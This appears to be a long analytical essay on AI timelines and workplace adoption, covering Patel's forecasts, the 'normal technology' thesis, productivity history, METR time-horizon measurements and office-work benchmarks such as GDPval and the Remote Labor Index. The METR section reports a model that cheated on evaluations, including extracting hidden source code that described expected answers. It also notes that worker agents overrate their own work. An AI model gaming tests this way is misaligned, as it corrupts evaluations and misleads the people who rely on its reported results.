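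Patel still thinks that agents lack abilities a worker needs. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he said that GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". He changed his forecast because he now thinks AI research resembles mathematics more than video editing, since researchers can measure whether a new training method produces a better model for the same computing power. He therefore accepts that automated researchers could supply the missing abilities. An *AI 2027* author had argued this in reply to his June 2025 essay, giving a 50% chance of human-like learning on the job by the end of 2028. In December 2025, Patel still found it "super implausible" that a researcher without a child's ability to learn could discover how to build that ability.

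Cindy Wu objected on X that choosing a good measure is most of the work, because a model can raise its score without becoming more capable. Patel answered that past advances proved useful well beyond the tests that inspired them. Researchers designed the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, and it also worked for images. His examples show that improvements can spread widely once someone finds them, but not that AI can decide which measures to trust. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed doesn't settle that either, because it applies to well-scoped tasks. So the list of missing abilities describes today's agents well, but it supports an AGI date in the 2030s only if AI research depends on the same abilities.

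### Why they don't blame slow companies

In December 2025 Patel dismissed slow adoption as "cope", an excuse for models that couldn't do the work. He quoted the researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled immigrants fit into a new economy quickly and that AGI could do the same. Patel argued that an AI worker should be even easier to take on, because it could read a company's files in minutes and an employer could copy one that had already proved itself instead of hiring someone untested.

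Patel also pointed to AI companies' revenue, which he put at about 10,000 times less than the tens of trillions of dollars that knowledge workers earn each year. With the AI Futures Project's figure of about $20 billion for that month, the gap is closer to a thousandfold. But revenue depends on price as well as ability. If competition made AI labor very cheap, AI could do a large share of office work while AI companies earned far less than the people who used to do it.

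For a company planning for 2029 to 2033, this view implies a long period of partial automation and then a rapid change. In December 2025 Patel expected AI companies to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without having automated all knowledge work. He also expected flawed early versions of continual learning to appear well before one that matched a person, so employers would have some warning. The sign would be an agent that does a job better in its sixth month than in its first without anyone rewriting its instructions. Until then, it would be risky to lose employees who know details such as which supplier bills freight separately.

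Claude Code quickly gained paying customers, which supports the claim that firms adopt agents fast once the agents are capable enough. But programmers often choose their own tools, and they can test a change and reverse it if it fails. A payroll manager can't so easily undo the mistake if an agent pays 3,000 people the wrong amount, and might reasonably wait to use one even if it were as capable as a good clerk.

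## The view that AI will spread as slowly as earlier technologies

People who hold the third view accept that AI may keep improving quickly, but they expect it to take decades to change most workplaces because companies, laws and habits change slowly. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, his regular co-author, made the best-known case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025.

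Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" to mean that it is a tool people can keep under control, and that its effects depend on how people use it. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. "Decades" is their median outcome, and they attach no probabilities to it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), they write that the *AI 2027* group often asks them what the world will look like in 2027, and that they answer that it will look much like 2025. They decline to describe 2035, because they think people and governments could still take the world in very different directions.

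### From a new model to a changed workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a research result to an economic effect into four stages. In a World Bank talk also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gave examples of each stage and described what limits its speed.

| Stage | Example | What slows it down | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Researchers crowding into the same few approaches | Standard tests of ability |
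| Product development | An AI code editor | Turning a capable model into a reliable product | Studies of how much it helps users |
| Adoption by users | People making simple apps with AI | Time to learn, and caution where mistakes are dangerous | Surveys |
| Reorganization of work | Products tailored to each individual | Changes to companies, laws and norms | Economic statistics |

After a laboratory trains a model that is better at spreadsheets, a software company still has to turn it into a payroll product that handles parental leave and backdated raises correctly almost every time. Payroll staff then spend months finding out what they can trust it with. Finally, their employer decides who approves the agent's payments and who is responsible for mistakes. A better model can shorten product development a lot, but it does much less to speed up decisions about responsibility.

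Some organizations get stuck at the last stage for a very long time. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology, although everyone involved can see the drawbacks of the delay.

Slow adoption may hold back the technology as well as its effects. Narayanan thinks models have learned what they can from the internet and now have to learn by doing, so developers need customers to use a product before they can improve it. Self-driving cars took decades partly for this reason. *Lab vs. Life*, an outside analysis of the argument, traces the development of Waymo's cars back 20 years. The argument is more convincing for payroll than for mathematics or coding, where a computer can check a model's work without any customers.

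### What changed in 2026

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor said little about AI that improves itself. They argued that a better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the AI, such as a regulation or a cautious customer. In a footnote, they admitted that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI did learn to improve itself.

That exception has since become more prominent. In July, Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, and gave self-improving AI as an example. He still thought no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. On November 10, the day the AI Futures Project moved its dates forward, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* a research organization whose work will include measuring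 progress toward self-improvement. They expect AI's abilities to keep growing quickly, but expect people and organizations to set the pace of change.

They also criticize people who identify an obstacle and stop there. If clinical trials delay new drugs, they ask whether regulators could speed up testing. A government or company that removes an obstacle would shorten the wait, so the estimate of "decades" is not fixed. Narayanan also disputes the goal of full automation. In October, Unger and Narayanan (2026) argued in *Steering AI Beyond Automation* that this is only one direction the technology could take, and that developers could put more effort into AI that makes workers more capable.

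The view concerns what happens after a model exists, so no new model can confirm or refute it. When GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025 and interest in their essay jumped, Narayanan and Kapoor told readers that neither a weak release nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of the view. The relevant evidence is how companies work, and they rely heavily on history for it.

### Electricity and computers

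The economist Paul David provided the standard comparison in *Computer and Dynamo*. He used the dynamo, an electric generator, to explain why computers had done so little for productivity by the late 1980s.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shafts to each machine. Many owners who switched to electricity replaced the engine with a big motor and kept the shafts. They gained almost nothing, according to *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, which summarizes David's argument. The large gains came when each machine had its own small motor. Without overhead shafts, owners could put up lighter, single-story buildings and arrange the machines in the order materials moved through them.

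Electric motors took about 40 years to supply half of the mechanical power in US factories, from the opening of the first central power stations in the early 1880s to around 1920. In 1899, they still supplied less than 5%, and only 3% of homes had electric light. In the 1920s, productivity growth in manufacturing was about five percentage points higher than in the decade before, and the economist Paul David credited the new motors with roughly half of the increase. He thought factory owners had been sensible to wait, because their old factories still worked.

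Computers followed a similar course. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." US output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995, and then by nearly 3% a year until 2004. *The dynamo the computer and ChatGPT* explains that a new technology can even make productivity look worse at first, because companies pay for equipment and training straight away but the extra output comes later.

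The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) adds the case of steam, whose gains came only after 1830, more than 60 years after James Watt patented his improved engine. Early on, the industries that used steam were too small a part of the British economy to affect overall productivity. The article also notes that computers raised productivity much faster than steam had. The history therefore supports expecting a delay with AI, but the delays have been getting shorter. The first microprocessor went on sale in 1971, about 24 years before US productivity growth picked up. If AI took half as long, counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the gains would show up in late 2034, just after the period this forecast covers. But three cases are far too few to establish a rule, and the starting dates are debatable.

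### How slow steps limit output

Economists also argue that if a product needs many steps and AI speeds up only some of them, the other steps limit total output. This argument doesn't depend on how long adoption takes.

Suppose a home insurer spends ten hours of staff time on each claim, eight on paperwork and two on visiting the damaged house. AI then does all the paperwork instantly, at no cost. Each claim still takes two hours of staff time, so if everyone switches to visits, each employee can handle five times as many claims. Making the AI better at paperwork would not increase that number. If the paperwork had taken only five of the ten hours, output per worker would double.

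If AI takes over a share *s* of the hours, output per worker can rise to at most 1/(1 − *s*) times its old level. The actual gain will be smaller if some of the paperwork staff can't assess a damaged roof, or if there aren't five times as many claims to settle.

The limit depends heavily on the last few tasks. Automating 90% of the hours instead of 80% raises the limit from five times to ten, and automating all of them removes it. The argument is therefore strong only while some necessary work can't be automated. The AI that Kokotajlo and his colleagues forecast would leave people very little desk work, but someone would still have to do physical tasks such as inspecting a roof.

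Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the same reasoning to whole economies in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). As automation makes some goods very cheap, people spend a larger share of their money on things that are still slow to produce. Growth then depends on work that is essential but hard to improve.

In law, a slow step can cancel out the gains from speeding up another. In February 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan published an essay with the law student Justin Curl in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, on why AI might not make legal help cheaper. If both sides in a lawsuit can produce far more documents for the same money, each needs more of them to keep up with the other, and a judge still has to read them. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that this problem is common, because earlier software has already sped up many of the steps that were easy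 to speed up.

### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, produced the best-known low estimate of AI's effect. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he concluded that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. Total factor productivity is the amount an economy produces from a given quantity of labor and capital.

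Acemoglu reached this figure by multiplication. He assumed that AI could do or help with about 20% of the work in the US economy, and that companies would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of that within ten years. On the resulting 4.6% of all work, he assumed AI would cut labor costs by about 27%, or total costs by about 14.4%, since companies also pay for buildings and equipment. A 14.4% saving on 4.6% of the economy is 0.66%.

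Later gains in capability cast doubt on all these assumptions. The 20% comes from researchers' 2023 ratings, made before agents could operate ordinary office software. The 23% comes from a study of AI that interprets images, for which companies often had to buy a separate system for each task. A general-purpose agent can do many tasks without that expense. The 27% is an average from experiments in which early AI tools helped people write documents or answer customers, so it doesn't cover agents that finish the work themselves. Acemoglu also assumed that scientific discoveries made with AI would add little within ten years, which is less certain after AI's results in mathematics in 2026.

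If AI could affect half of all work, companies found it profitable to use for half of that work, and it cut labor costs there by half, the same method would give a gain of about 6.7% over ten years. That is ten times Acemoglu's estimate but still only about 0.65% a year. To get the transformation that the AI Futures Project expects, AI would have to take over most work, and companies would have to let it do so quickly. Better models make the first condition more likely, but they are much weaker evidence that companies will move quickly.

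### Why AI might spread faster than electricity

One difference from earlier technologies is that customers don't need new factories to use AI. AI companies have to build data centers, but an insurer's office already has computers and an internet connection, and an agent can use the staff's existing programs. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They recall that families in the 1990s waited years for computer prices to fall, whereas a new AI feature reaches its users at once. They think this has made AI spread only slightly faster, because people still have to learn to use it and companies have to reorganize.

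Unlike the electric motor, AI can help with its own installation. An agent could read a company's payroll procedures, write the software that links payroll to the bank, and test itself on last year's payslips. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict speed limits apply to its progress. Installation still takes a lot of human work. By 2025, OpenAI was sending engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to fit its models into their operations. A more capable agent might replace most of those engineers, but the customer's managers would still have to agree on what it may do without asking permission.

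Chatbots have gained users quickly. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor played down ChatGPT's early growth, pointing out that it reached 100 million users in about two months but took roughly another year to reach 200 million. Growth later sped up again, and OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, less than four years after it released ChatGPT.

Their better answer is that you can't tell much about how people use AI from how many people use it. In his World Bank talk, Narayanan said that 40% of US adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on a given day. A majority of US doctors told the American Medical Association that they used AI, but many of those uses were routine, such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot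 for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. These figures are old by AI standards, and newer evidence on how companies use agents matters more.

Individuals using AI is also different from a firm reorganizing around it. Suppose 200 employees of a wholesaler use a chatbot to draft emails and summarize contracts, and each saves half an hour a day. Every invoice still goes through the same three approvals, and suppliers get paid no sooner. Factories made a similarly limited change when they replaced a steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts that carried power to the machines. To gain more, the wholesaler could let an agent pay every invoice under $500 and have a clerk check a sample afterward. The software might take a week to set up, but the company would also need new rules, an auditor who accepts them and a manager willing to take the blame for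 errors.

However, AI could spread slowly at first and then speed up. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) grants that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. No earlier technology could take over the work of adapting a company to it. New companies could also avoid much of that work. An insurer founded in 2028 would have no old claims department to reorganize, so it could design every procedure around agents from the start, although it would still need a license and customers who trusted it. If companies like that win a large share of their markets by the early 2030s, the forecast of "decades" will have been too slow, even if most older firms have hardly changed.

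## Will the tasks agents can do keep getting longer?

An insurer founded in 2028 could build its claims department around agents only if agents could manage long pieces of work by then. Most forecasts of when they will be able to start from METR's time horizon. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". It also observes that people who share METR's chart often imply that AI will soon replace a large share of office workers, but the chart measures something much narrower.

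### How METR measures a time horizon

METR uses tasks that a computer can mark, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, so successful attempts of 2 and 8 hours give a length of 4 hours. Where it has no reliable timings, it estimates the length.

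METR then gives each AI agent six separate attempts at every task. Its staff look for runs in which the agent cheated, and rescore them if necessary. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person would need. One way to write the curve is:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k)

Here *t* is the human time, *H* is the 50% horizon, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the formula gives one half.

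Suppose an agent attempts four tasks, with the results below. A curve with *H* = 8 hours and *k* = 1 fits them well.

| Human time | Successful runs out of six | Success rate on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 6 | 94% |
| 2 hours | 5 | 80% |
| 8 hours | 3 | 50% |
| 32 hours | 1 | 20% |

This agent has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and an 80% horizon of 2 hours. On the same curve, it would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person about five minutes or less. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

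The 8 hours in an 8-hour horizon is how long the tasks take people. Agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, so an agent can be much more reliable on some than on others. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks close to its horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer could therefore get better than 50% reliability by finding out which tasks an agent always gets right.

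### The results from 2025 to mid-2026

In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In August Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research saw signs of faster growth, with the horizon doubling about every 135 days so far that year, compared with 185 days in 2024.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. The doubling time stayed at 196 days when measured since 2019, but it was 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The old task set had given 165 days since 2023, so part of this speedup came from the choice of tasks. Changing the test alone raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%.

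| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

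The Opus 4.6 result surprised even experts. Ajeya Cotra of METR had predicted in mid-January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By early March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) expected it to be over 100 hours, if it could still be measured.

The wide interval for Opus 4.6 reflects how difficult the model had become to measure. To locate a model's 50% point, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, and it was running out of them. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 longest software engineering tasks at least some of the time. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in its suite that take 8 hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. According to Understanding AI, David Rein of METR warned on Twitter that people should take the noise in the result seriously.

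On May 8, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The model's 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes. METR has more tasks and better human timings at that length, so the 80% horizon is a safer starting point for a forecast than the 50% horizon.

Cheating has also made it harder to measure what agents can do. When METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how it treated attempts to cheat. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. A company would have the same problem if it paid an agent for every customer complaint closed, since the agent could close complaints without resolving them.

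### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgment

METR released a harder set of tests on November 20, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on abilities that matter for automating AI research. They add in the full title that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

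Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, takes these figures from The Information, a technology news outlet, and notes that most of the human times are estimates. METR originally reported a doubling every seven months, so task length is now doubling about twice as fast. Faisal mistakenly gives METR's original figure as four months, which makes the pace look almost unchanged.

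Results on the judgment tasks were less impressive. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR, whose researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Yet METR also rated Opus 5.5's work "borderline above the bar", when models had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal's article opens by saying that no model cleared the bar, which contradicts that rating. The most likely explanation is that a design can barely meet a minimum standard and still not be worth a researcher's time.

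In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that judgment tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". There are too few of them to calculate a doubling time, and a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" can't be converted into hours. We can therefore infer little from the 3.6-month trend about when an agent could decide which of two failing products a company should drop.

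### How solid the trend is

Outside analysts have criticized the individual time horizons more than the speed of growth. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, which changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in those times as large as the usual difference between two people would make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

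ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. If it did, METR underestimated how long those tasks would take an ordinary expert. The newest models, which are the ones that solve such tasks, would then have longer horizons than METR reports, and the doubling time would be shorter.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

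This casts doubt on any trend that starts with GPT-4, whose horizon was 3.5 minutes. But growth has also been fast above 30 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 1 hour and Opus 4.6's was about 12 hours a year later, a doubling about every three and a half months. Opus 4.6's confidence interval allows a doubling time of anywhere from two to five months. Even five months would be faster than the trend METR reported in 2025.

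### When agents could do a month-long task

A person who works 2,000 hours a year works about 167 hours a month. To get from Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in April 2026 to 167 hours, the horizon has to grow 54-fold, which takes 5.75 doublings:

log₂(167 / 3.1) ≈ 5.75

Those doublings take about 21 months at 3.6 months each, ending around the start of 2028, or just over 40 months at seven months each, ending in about August 2029. This assumes that the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon, and METR has found the two trends very similar.

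| Doubling time | Basis | Month-long task at 80% | Year-long task at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 months (89 days) | Trend since 2024, Time Horizon 1.1 | September 2027 | July 2028 |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 update | Start of 2028 | Early 2029 |
| 4.3 months (131 days) | Trend since 2023, Time Horizon 1.1 | Spring 2028 | August 2029 |
| 7 months | Original 2025 paper | August 2029 | September 2031 |
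| 12 months | A severe slowdown, for illustration | January 2032 | August 2035 |

The doubling time affects the forecast more than the starting point does. If Mythos Preview's true horizon were 2.3 times shorter, agents would need another 1.2 doublings to reach month-long tasks, which would take about four months on the 3.6-month trend. Switching to the seven-month trend would delay month-long tasks by more than a year and a half.

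The trend could also change partway. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months until this December and every seven months after that, agents would reach a month-long task around the start of 2029. If each doubling after December took a year instead, they would reach it in mid-2030. They would still be short of it at the end of 2033 only if each doubling took more than two years, or if Mythos Preview's horizon had been greatly overestimated.

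None of these dates is a forecast of when agents will be able to do anyone's job. METR's tasks are like those given to a new hire or freelancer who knows nothing about the project. An employee who already knows the code could often finish them much sooner. METR also expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. Its tasks have clear instructions and a definite right answer, and agents scored substantially lower when METR's researchers judged all of their work instead of relying on automatic tests. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that task lengths measured inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than METR's chart implies.

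Many office jobs don't contain a month-long task. METR counts a task as long only if it is one piece of work that people can't easily split up. A clerk who spends a month on 1,000 invoices, at ten minutes each, has done a ten-minute task 1,000 times. For that clerk's employer, an agent's reliability matters more than the length of the tasks it can do. An agent with the curve in the worked example would succeed on 98% of ten-minute tasks and get about 20 of the 1,000 invoices wrong. Agents with longer horizons usually make fewer errors on short tasks too, but the employer would still have to find the remaining errors.

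### What could slow the growth

AI companies need more and more computing power to keep improving their models. Some of the recent speedup may have come from a large expansion of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, which can't continue at the same rate. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of the computing power for a model's training, a company can increase it tenfold and raise the total by only 9%. Once it uses half, another tenfold increase requires five and a half times as much computing power in total. On this reasoning, growth in task length should slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the budget, but METR's November result shows no return to the seven-month pace so far.

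Paying for that computing power could become harder. On November 5, 2026, the Nasdaq Composite share index fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Investors worried about how companies would finance AI and whether the spending would pay off. Later that month, the Bank of England warned that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which meant trouble in one area could spread. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds during the year, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026).

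A fall in share prices doesn't remove computers that companies already have, but it could limit computing power later if lenders then refuse to fund data centers that would have opened in a year or two. Investors hadn't abandoned AI in November. Newsroom America called Anthropic's stock market debut, two weeks after the Nasdaq's fall, a blockbuster. If a lack of funding did hold back computing power from 2028, the effect would depend on how fast horizons had grown by then. On the 3.6-month trend, agents would already be able to do month-long tasks, and the shortage would mainly delay year-long ones. On the seven-month trend, the shortage would begin before agents could do month-long tasks.

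Data centers also need land, electricity and permission. On November 3, US voters sided against them in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents complain about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. These votes don't show that total construction will fall, because a data center rejected by one town may be built in another town or country. But they make delays more likely, and a company can't use the chips it has bought until it has a building with enough power.

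Suitable training data could also run short. An agent that works four times as fast as a person might finish an attempt at a one-hour task in 15 minutes. An attempt at a month-long task would take it about 42 hours, and it might learn only whether the finished product worked. Developers could reward progress at intermediate steps, but someone has to decide what counts as progress. Developers would also have to create thousands of realistic month-long projects for agents to practice on, each with a reliable way to grade the result.

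A shortage of hard tests makes agents' progress harder to measure without slowing it. If models pass nearly everything METR gives them, their measured horizons may level off while their ability continues to grow. Timing five experts on a month-long task would take five person-months of skilled labor. Future horizon measurements will therefore rely even more on estimates, and a company planning for 2030 may learn more by testing agents on its own past projects.

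### What could make it faster

Horizons would grow faster than exponentially if each doubling took less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. Agents would then reach month-long tasks around August 2027, about four months earlier than on the steady trend. Even infinitely many doublings would take only 36 months in total, so the horizon would become infinite in April 2029.

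An agent would have an infinite horizon if it were at least as reliable as an expert on tasks of every length, because no task would be long enough to mark its limit. A horizon that grows exponentially at a steady rate never becomes infinite. People who expect AI to match experts at everything therefore have a reason to expect growth to become faster than exponential at some point, though not by any particular date.

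One possible cause is AI speeding up its own development, which Lifland and colleagues think is already happening. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if this acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Another is that very long projects may not be much harder than fairly long ones. In March, Cotra argued that a team can divide a month-long software project into parts, such as a checkout page and an inventory page, although several people can't usefully split the work of fixing one bug. A project that takes years is mostly a collection of shorter tasks. Once agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could manage longer projects by dividing the work among the others. Agents can also write far more detailed records than a human team would, because they are cheap to run and don't tire of the work.

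Cotra doubts that this will fully work. People on a long project benefit from understanding the whole of it, and dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs that understanding might itself take two months. But it could work for many software projects. By early 2026 agents had written a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. A person would need weeks or months to write one, much longer than the agents' measured horizons. The compiler had an unusually precise specification, which an office relocation or a new pay scheme rarely has.

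The measurements don't yet show doubling times getting steadily shorter. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that a steady exponential fitted much better than a hyperbolic curve, which becomes infinite at a fixed date. Growth has since proved faster for recent models than for older ones, but a single change of pace around 2024 would also explain that. The latest doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is longer than the 89 days METR calculated in January for the period since 2024. Because METR changed the tasks in between, the two figures can't show that growth has slowed, but they also don't support the idea that it is still accelerating.

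## Do test results carry over to paid work?

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a right answer, but few employees get work like that. Several groups have tested agents on work closer to what companies pay for. The best agents match professionals on most neatly prepared office tasks and complete about two in five freelance projects well enough to satisfy a client. They still fall short of the standard that one research group sets for its own staff.

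### Why a high score can overstate usefulness

One task in GDPval, OpenAI's test of office work, is to write a quote on behalf of a medical equipment manufacturer. The agent gets the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices, looks up the World Health Organization standards that apply, and produces an Excel file. At a real manufacturer, an account manager might first have to find out which of three price lists is current, phone the client to ask what "delivery included" means, and remember that the sales director has stopped approving discounts above 10%. A model can score very well on the test without being able to do any of these things.

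*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews three tests of office and freelance work and finds the same limitation in all of them: the agent receives one set of instructions, works alone and hands in one set of files. No one changes the request partway through, and no company policy restricts the work. APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and corporate law, is messier than the other two because the relevant documents are mixed in with duplicates and unrelated projects. In February 2026 the best model scored only 30% on it, although the tasks took professionals about two hours on average. But the test's makers had also adjusted the tasks to make them hard for models, so the clutter may explain only part of the low score.

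Tests are also biased toward tasks that a computer can mark, because marking thousands of attempts by hand is expensive. Models learn such tasks best, so these tests measure agents where they are likely to be strongest. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) adds that developers sometimes train models for a particular test.

### GDPval: matching professionals on prepared tasks

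OpenAI started from the nine industries that contribute most to US economic output and picked 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all, which take a professional about seven hours each on average. Other experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and choose the better one or declare a tie.

By February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of these comparisons and tied another 14%, so its work was at least as good as the professional's 74% of the time. The testing company Artificial Analysis has compared newer models on its own version of the test, GDPval-AA. According to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 1861 there, more than 100 points ahead of Claude Fable 5. These scores are Elo ratings, which are based on head-to-head comparisons. On the usual scale, a 100-point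 lead means winning about 64% of the time. Brand and Burnham describe GDPval-AA as comparing models only with one another, so a score of 1861 can't be converted into a share of tasks on which AI matches a professional.

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* notes that models matched experts on GDPval soon after its release, while AI's effect on the economy stayed small. This suggests that the test overstates what agents can do at work, but the evidence is weak because companies would have needed time to adopt even a perfect agent.

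GDPval has smaller faults too. About 5% of its tasks assume a date that has since passed. One asks for a forecast-style analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and an agent with web access can now look up what happened. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, also object to choosing occupations by their share of the economy. They think a test should concentrate on fields where the most expensive models are worth the money. Their rival test covers chip design and quantitative trading but leaves out government and real estate. That focus makes sense for following the best models, but GDPval's breadth is an advantage for someone who wants to know about ordinary office work.

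### The Remote Labor Index: work a client would accept

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 real projects, most of them bought from freelancers on the website Upwork. Each project includes the client's brief, the files needed to do the work and the professional's finished version. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few were much bigger, which raised the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

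Three trained judges compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The majority decides, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but a design could meet every item and still look amateurish. The judges agreed 94% of the time, but high agreement was easy to reach because almost every project failed in 2025, and two judges who rejected everything would have agreed 100% of the time. The researchers expect agreement to fall as the agents' work becomes more sophisticated.

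| Date | Best agent | Automation rate | Next best |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 2.1% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 3.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8%, first published as 16.1% | 8.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | About 21% |

The July score has two versions because US export controls interrupted the test after 218 projects, as 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reported. Fable 5 had passed about 35 of those projects, or 16.1%. The current figure of 15.8% corresponds to 38 of all 240 projects.

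Fable 5.2's 41.3% is about 99 of the 240 projects. If those projects were a random sample of such work, the margin of error would be roughly six percentage points either way, and Fable 5.2's lead over the next models would be too large to be luck. An agent that satisfies two clients in five is much more useful commercially than one that satisfies one in 40, at least where clients can quickly tell good work from bad.

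### How much of the rise came from the test conditions

Better models account for only part of the improvement, because the testers also gave agents more time, software and money. In 2025, according to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, an agent could spend $30 on each project and at first had to finish within an hour. By July 2026, it had up to 24 hours, access to more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run.

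The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes another addition, a second agent that acts as a critic. The worker agent tends to overrate its own work. The critic opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the work with the brief, as a demanding client would. The worker then revises until the critic approves the work or the spending limit is reached.

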